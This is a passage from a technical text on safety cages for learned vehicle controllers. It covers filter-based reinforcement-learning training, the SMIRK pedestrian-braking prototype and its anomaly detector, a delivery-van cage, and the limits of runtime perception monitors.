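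Even with the largest penalty, networks broke the limits when the researchers removed the filter, though less often. A network that flies the path well on its own may therefore still need a cage to stay within its limits.

Squaring the correction avoids the problem of equal rewards. In the car with a headway of 0.8 seconds, the highest permitted pedal command is −0.7. Full throttle (1.0) needs a correction of 1.7, and light braking (−0.3) needs a correction of 0.4. The squares are 2.89 and 0.16, so the network loses less reward the closer its command is to the limit. The Surrey penalty was 0.1 in both cases. It gave the network a reason to avoid forbidden commands, but the network couldn't learn from it which of two forbidden commands was nearer to a permitted one, so it first had to find the permitted commands by random exploration.

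Yang, Werner and colleagues separated the effects of the filter and the penalty in *CBF-RL* (2025). They trained networks with a barrier-based filter to steer a simulated point around obstacles to a goal, then tested the networks in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
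| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the network trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained with no protection. The penalty accounted for nearly all the success in these tests, and adding the filter during training raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. Training with both then led to success in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. Using the filter also prevented violations during training, which matters when the learner is a real machine.

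Yang and colleagues used the combined method to train a humanoid robot that avoids obstacles and climbs stairs without a filter. Filters have drawbacks on such robots because they need computing time and good estimates of the robot's state. *HULK* (2026) uses the same approach for humanoids that push and carry things, and acknowledges that removing the filter also removes its theoretical guarantee. In the navigation task, removing the filter from the best network raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%, which may be acceptable for a slow laboratory robot but not for a car.

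### The recorded command and the type of cage

After each step, the training program records the situation, the command, the reward and the next situation. If the cage has intervened, the program can record either the network's proposal or the command that the cage sent instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed command, because otherwise the critic learns to associate results with commands that the machine never carried out.

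Recording the corrected command works only with some algorithms. Off-policy algorithms can learn from commands that another controller chose, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allow recording either the corrected command or the network's original proposal. On-policy algorithms require every recorded command to come from the current network, so they need the original proposal. When Hamilton and colleagues recorded the corrected command with an on-policy algorithm, the networks balanced the pendulum for all 200 time steps with the cage but for only 65 on average without it. In one two-dimensional docking set-up, no network trained this way docked, with or without the cage. With an off-policy algorithm, recording the corrected command worked as well on the pendulum as the alternatives.

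Developers can also build the cage into the network as its last layer. Training can then calculate directly how a change in the network's output would change the executed command. For a clamp, the calculated change is zero whenever the output is outside the limits, so the problem of a missing training signal recurs in a different form. Markgraf and colleagues found that the problem did more harm in this design than in one that treats the cage as part of the network's surroundings. With a suitable extra penalty, however, the built-in cage matched or outperformed the other design.

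The type of cage also affects training. Hamilton and colleagues compared cages that switch to a backup controller with filters that adjust the command gradually. Some cages of each kind used a boundary calculated in advance, and others simulated the backup manoeuvre at every step. The networks that performed best without a cage had been trained with a switch at a boundary calculated in advance. The researchers attribute this to the more varied experience a network gets when a switch leaves it alone until the last moment, whereas a gradual filter keeps it away from the boundary. Hard switching also tends to cause chatter, so the cage that works best in training may be a poor choice for a car with passengers.

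### Keeping the cage after training

A network's dependence on its cage matters much less if the cage stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfect filter does not lower the performance a network can eventually reach if the same filter remains on afterwards. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe command with a safe one and leaves safe commands unchanged.

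A perfect filter does not change the best safe driver's commands, so a network can drive that way during training and earn the full reward for it. The filter also makes every executed command safe, so no network behind it can do better than the best safe driver. A network that earns the most reward possible with the filter on must therefore drive as well as the best safe driver, even if the commands it proposes in dangerous situations are useless.

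In two simulated driving tasks, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop safely allowed no violations during training in any of five repetitions. Networks trained with the filter earned final rewards at least as high as those trained without one. *FAITH* (2026) follows the same principle. Its network adapts to a filter that stays on, and the reward contains no safety term.

Few real cages meet the definition of a perfect filter. The Surrey cage, for example, might have overridden the simulator's driver program even though that program never crashed the car. If a cage blocks safe commands, the proof no longer rules out a loss of performance. The proof also covers only the result at the end of training and gives no limit on how long training will take.

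Adding a cage only after training can greatly reduce performance. The drones that trained without a filter lost about 10% of their return when they received one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found a larger effect with simulated four-legged robots that tried to run past each other to a touchdown line. Robots that trained and played with a learned filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90%. Robots trained with four other methods received the same filter only for the games, and the best of these methods won 53.5%. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter late lowered the win rate for three of the four methods, in one case from 68% to 46%. The robots that received the filter late kept issuing commands that it had to override.

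A network trained with a filter can come to rely on it less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trains a network to plan the path of a drifting car. The filter changed the planned curves a great deal at first and much less later.

A network that relies on its cage weakens the case for giving the cage a high ASIL and the network a low one. In the earlier example, a dangerous command reached the pedals once in 10 million hours. If training with the cage leaves a network that issues dangerous commands 1,000 times as often, one would reach the pedals every 10,000 hours. Developers therefore have good reason to penalise the cage's interventions during training and to test the network in simulation with the cage off, even if the cage will always be on in the car.

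## Cages that depend on learned perception

A cage for following another car needs only distances and speeds, but many other limits also depend on what an object is. Radar can measure the distance to an object, but telling a pedestrian from a plastic bag usually takes a camera. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks. The limits placed on one unverified network may therefore depend on the output of another.

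Two research prototypes handle the dependence on learned perception differently. SMIRK, an emergency-braking system, uses a learned monitor to check whether another network's input resembles that network's training data. The connected dependability cage, built for delivery vans, stops the van for anything in its path, without using object recognition.

### SMIRK's cage can only cancel braking

SMIRK is open-source software that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. It came out of SMILE, a series of Swedish projects that began in 2016 and included the 2019 survey of practitioners. According to Vinnova's *SMILE II*, a project summary from Sweden's innovation agency, the second project (2017–2019) demonstrated two cages for perception networks in a simulator, but running them on automotive hardware required further work. The third project built SMIRK, which Borg, Henriksson and colleagues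 describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and a short program calculates the time to collision. If it is four seconds or more, nothing further happens.
2. A neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, the pedestrian detector, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
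4. Hand-written rules reject physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If every check agrees, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

The safety cage consists of steps 3 and 4. It passes or blocks a yes-or-no decision rather than clamping a number, and if it blocks the decision, SMIRK does not brake. Because the cage runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, it can cancel braking but never add it. The Surrey cage, by contrast, could add braking but never reduce it.

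The project's hazard analysis explains the choice. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe failure, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

### How the anomaly detector scores an image

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The first half compresses the image by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers, and the second half tries to rebuild the image from them. The team trained it on images that nearly all showed pedestrians, expecting it to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is

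error = average of (original pixel value − rebuilt pixel value)²

and the cage rejects any image with an error above 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a typical difference of √0.004, or about 6% of the range.

The team counted the known outliers among the validation images and set the threshold so that about the same number of images would exceed it. This determines how many images the cage rejects but not which ones. For example, if there were 100 outliers and the autoencoder rebuilt 30 of them well, the cage would reject the other 70 outliers and 30 pedestrians.

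When the autoencoder received the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. The team therefore cut out the detected object and stretched it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. At close range the scores still did not separate cylinders from pedestrians, probably because the training data contained few close-ups, so the team turned the check off within 10 metres. Once the cage has rejected an object, it treats that object as an anomaly in every later image.

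### Fewer false detections and more missed pedestrians

For the final test, separate engineers used figures not in the development data: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. The table covers images of figures within 80 metres of the car unless it gives another distance.

| Result | Detector alone | Detector with cage |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
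| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Miss rate within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The cage rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. But it added nine missed pedestrians for each false detection it removed, and all the additional misses were within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. The trade-off was even worse than that ratio, because about half of the detector's 330 false detections were children whose outlines it had drawn inaccurately, and braking for them would have been correct.

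The construction worker accounted for 92% of the additional misses. The detector recognised him almost every time, but the cage rejected 3.8% of those detections. His clothing may have looked too different from what the two men and one woman in the development data wore. In an earlier test without him, the cage cut false detections within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and added only 20 misses.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, including a limit of 7% on misses within 50 metres. Another requirement, as written, allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the team checked the result against a limit of 3%. With the cage, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, which meets only the looser limit.

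These rates also understate the effect of permanent rejection, because a single bad image could cancel braking for a pedestrian. At ten images a second, a 3.8% chance of rejection per image would give a 32% chance of at least one rejection in a second, if the images were independent. Consecutive images are very similar, so the true figure is probably lower.

The complete SMIRK system did well in simulation. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, it braked as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds, and it never braked in the 13 scenarios with basic shapes. Two scenarios still ended in a collision, both with a pedestrian who started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact, and in the other it hit the pedestrian at almost its full 16 m/s.

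The safety case covers narrow conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight and with clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line. The only other objects are basic shapes, so the results give little evidence of how the system would handle road signs or animals. Even under these conditions, the machine-learning part alone required 34 pieces of evidence. RISE, the Swedish research institute that publishes the code, forbids its use in real vehicles and leaves compliance with ISO 26262 outside the project.

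### A van that stops for anything in its way

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) presents a cage for a van that drives itself to a meeting point while a postman delivers parcels on foot. There may be nobody on board, so the cage cannot rely on a driver in the vehicle.

The cage has two on-board monitors. The first uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone along its braking path, then checks whether LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, has detected anything inside. The zone gets longer as the van speeds up and bends as the van turns. It has an inner part and a slightly larger outer part, which gives some warning. The second monitor compares the sharpness of each camera image with a threshold, so it can detect leaves covering the lens. Neither monitor has to identify objects. The original design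 also included a monitor for unfamiliar driving situations, but the project did not build it.

If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop, and only a person can release the brake. A remote operator studies the LiDAR and camera views and chooses one of five modes: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote control, control by someone in the van, or emergency stop.

Limited autonomous driving reduces both the van's speed and the size of its safe zone. In the team's example, the van stops at a narrow point in the road because the zone contains an obstacle. The operator switches to the limited mode, and the van passes slowly. Without the operator, the cage can only stop the van. A smaller zone is reasonable at lower speed because the van needs less distance to stop. With braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 3.1 metres from 20 km/h but only 0.8 metres from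 10 km/h.

The team tried the cage on a model car and then on a full-size van with eight LiDAR sensors and four cameras. On a test track, the van drove towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and stopped at least one metre short of it. It also completed several laps without an unnecessary stop. However, the team adjusted the zone and the LiDAR filters during these tests to get those results, and did not measure how often the cage missed obstacles or stopped the van unnecessarily. They left moving obstacles to future work. From 50 km/h, the same braking would take 19 metres, so the tests are weak evidence for ordinary traffic.

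Some perception problems remained even without recognition. Stray LiDAR points can look like obstacles, so the team filtered them out by grouping nearby points into objects and ignoring points near the ground. The ground filter did not always separate the road surface from the relevant points.

### How reliably monitors detect unfamiliar inputs

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) casts doubt on the method behind SMIRK's cage. It shows that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild an anomaly far from all its training data. In the simplest example, every normal point lies on a diagonal line, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). The autoencoder learns the line, so it also rebuilds (100, 100) without error and the anomaly goes undetected. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders have this flaw and demonstrate it experimentally in nonlinear ones, including some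 for images.

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, explain that an autoencoder with too much freedom rebuilds anomalies, while one with too little rejects normal examples because it loses the legitimate differences between them. They propose training the autoencoder on slightly altered images and penalizing it for reproducing the alteration instead of the original. This improved detection on standard tests, but the method's guarantee applies only to alterations like those in training.

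Networks also make mistakes on familiar images. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could predict that a detector would miss a person in an ordinary photograph. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, three standard monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs scored 52% to 54%. A new monitor, trained on examples of the detector's own failures, scored 93%.

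The new monitor was less reliable under new visual conditions, such as paintings and bad weather, where its average score was 80%. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% without a monitor. In bad weather, the monitor raised the detection rate only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

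Dario and colleagues measured how many results are lost when such monitors reject images. Their network located runways in simulated images of landing approaches, some of them outside the intended conditions. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, another compared brightness and three other image properties with the training data, and a third checked for unusual activity inside the network. An image counted as rejected if any monitor flagged it.

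| Network's result | Monitors accepted it | Monitors rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.7% of images | 31.1% |
| Wrong | 10.5% | 9.7% |

The monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20% to 18%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the systems would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

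In a second test, with dense artificial fog, the image-property monitor rejected 95% of images, although the network was still correct on 71%.

### How a perception error changes the limit

SMIRK's cage returns only yes or no, but the same perception errors would affect a cage that clamps a pedal command. Such a cage could use the stopping-speed limit from the red-light example, (√(2ad) − v)/k, for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 22 m/s. As before, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and k is 5 m/s.

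| Actual road | What perception reports | Upper limit on the pedal |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 40 m | Pedestrian at 40 m | −0.4 |
| Pedestrian at 40 m | Pedestrian at 45 m | −0.16 |
| Pedestrian at 40 m | Empty road | 1 |
| Empty road | Pedestrian at 40 m | −0.4 |

A margin for sensor error can cover a five-metre error in the measured distance to a pedestrian, but not a pedestrian the perception system misses, because the cage then has no distance to subtract the margin from. The cage sets no limit when it should be forcing the car to brake, and the network may command full throttle. If the perception system detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the cage forces the car to brake when the road ahead is clear, which is dangerous if a lorry is close behind.

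Designers can trade missed dangers against needless stops by choosing how many components must agree before the vehicle brakes. SMIRK brakes only if the radar, the detector, the anomaly detector and the rules all agree. If each passed 99% of real pedestrians and they erred independently, only 96% would pass all four. The van, by contrast, stops if either check fails, which leads to fewer missed dangers but more needless stops.

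The number of perception errors also depends on how often the cage uses perception. SMIRK's requirements permit one false detection per 1,000 images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that ran continuously could make 36 false detections an hour. SMIRK has far fewer opportunities for error because it uses the camera only when the radar indicates an imminent collision.

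### When the network and its monitor fail together

SMIRK's two networks use the same camera, so dirt on the lens affects both. The anomaly detector also runs only on the areas where the pedestrian detector has found someone, so it cannot catch a pedestrian that the pedestrian detector missed.

Some monitors are even more closely tied to the network they check. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that is built after training by storing the pattern of active units in a late layer for each image the network classified correctly. In operation, the monitor warns if the current pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a set number of units.

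In a test on handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of images. When the monitor required an exact match, it flagged 7.7% of all images and caught about 69% of the errors. When it tolerated two differences, it flagged only 0.6% but caught about 16%. This kind of monitor adds little computation because the network has already calculated the activity. But developers have to rebuild it whenever they retrain the network, and it gives no warning if an unfamiliar object produces a familiar pattern.

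Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor is more independent because it compares the detector's internal activity with the output of a separately trained vision network. But the detector and the vision network receive the same image, and neither can detect a child hidden behind a parked car.

A cage offers better protection when it uses different sensors from the driving software. On the van, the LiDAR check still works when leaves cover the camera. But if the driving software relies on the same LiDAR, a fault in it can affect both the software and the cage. A falsely low speed reading would also shrink the van's zone, much as it would loosen openpilot's speed-dependent steering limits.

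### How delay makes a limit out of date

By the time a limit takes effect, the observation behind it is out of date. In SMIRK's system tests, the recognition software typically took 22 milliseconds per image and never more than 52. At 70 km/h, a car travels one metre in 52 milliseconds, and another 1.9 metres between images if the camera takes ten a second.

A cage can compensate for a known delay. For a stationary object, it multiplies the car's speed by the age of the observation and subtracts the result from the measured distance. For a moving object, it also has to allow for the object's own speed. This compensation requires a reliable time stamp on every image.

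Checks that make perception more reliable can add to the delay. A rule that an object must appear in three consecutive images would remove errors that last for only one image, but it would add 0.2 seconds, or 3.9 metres of travel at 70 km/h. A second vision network also takes time to run. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay their monitor adds, but they suggest running it on only some of the images in a video. Between those images, the cage would have to rely on an earlier result.

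### Which limit to use when the monitor is unsure or silent

A monitor may report no objects because the road is empty or because its program has crashed. If the software represents both cases as an empty list, a crash removes the cage's limit. The monitor should therefore send regular messages even when the road is empty, such as "nothing within 80 metres", so that the cage can detect when they stop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends monitoring data flow and delays as well as sensor data and the network's results.

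When messages stop, the cage could keep using the stretch of road last reported clear and shorten it by the distance the car has driven since. Suppose the last message reported 80 metres of clear road and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop, so it can drive on for two seconds before the cage has to brake. A brief dropout would not affect the ride. This assumes that nobody steps into the clear stretch. A person running at 3 m/s covers six metres in two seconds, so the cage should brake much sooner next to a busy pavement.

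If the monitor is unsure, the best response depends on the harm each error would do. Let p be the probability that a reported pedestrian is real. Braking does less harm on average if

p > F/(F + M)

where F is the harm from braking for nothing and M is the harm from failing to brake for a real pedestrian. If M is 50 times F, the cage should brake whenever p is above 2%. If the two are equal, it should brake only above 50%.

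This helps explain why the two prototypes respond to a bad image in opposite ways. SMIRK does not brake, because its driver can still react to a pedestrian but cannot undo ghost braking. The van stops, because there may be no driver on board and a needless stop at low speed does little harm. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a monitor should warn by default if its input is random. Their monitor accepts an image only if two vectors of 64 numbers, one from each network, point in nearly the same direction, which random vectors almost never do.

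A milder response reduces F, so the cage can act on weaker evidence. It could block acceleration or impose a lower speed limit, rather than trigger an emergency stop, until the monitor's confidence recovers. Slowing from 22 to 15 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 48 metres to 22.5 and gives the monitor time to process more images.

The cage then needs a rule for lifting the restriction. SMIRK never lifts a rejection, and the van waits for a person. An automatic rule might require ten accepted images in a row, which takes about a second. If the monitors accepted only 59% of images, as in the runway test, and each image were independent, ten in a row would be accepted about 0.5% of the time. Consecutive real images tend to be similar, so the restriction would end more often than this figure suggests, but the car would still spend much of its time driving slowly on roads that its network could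 handle.
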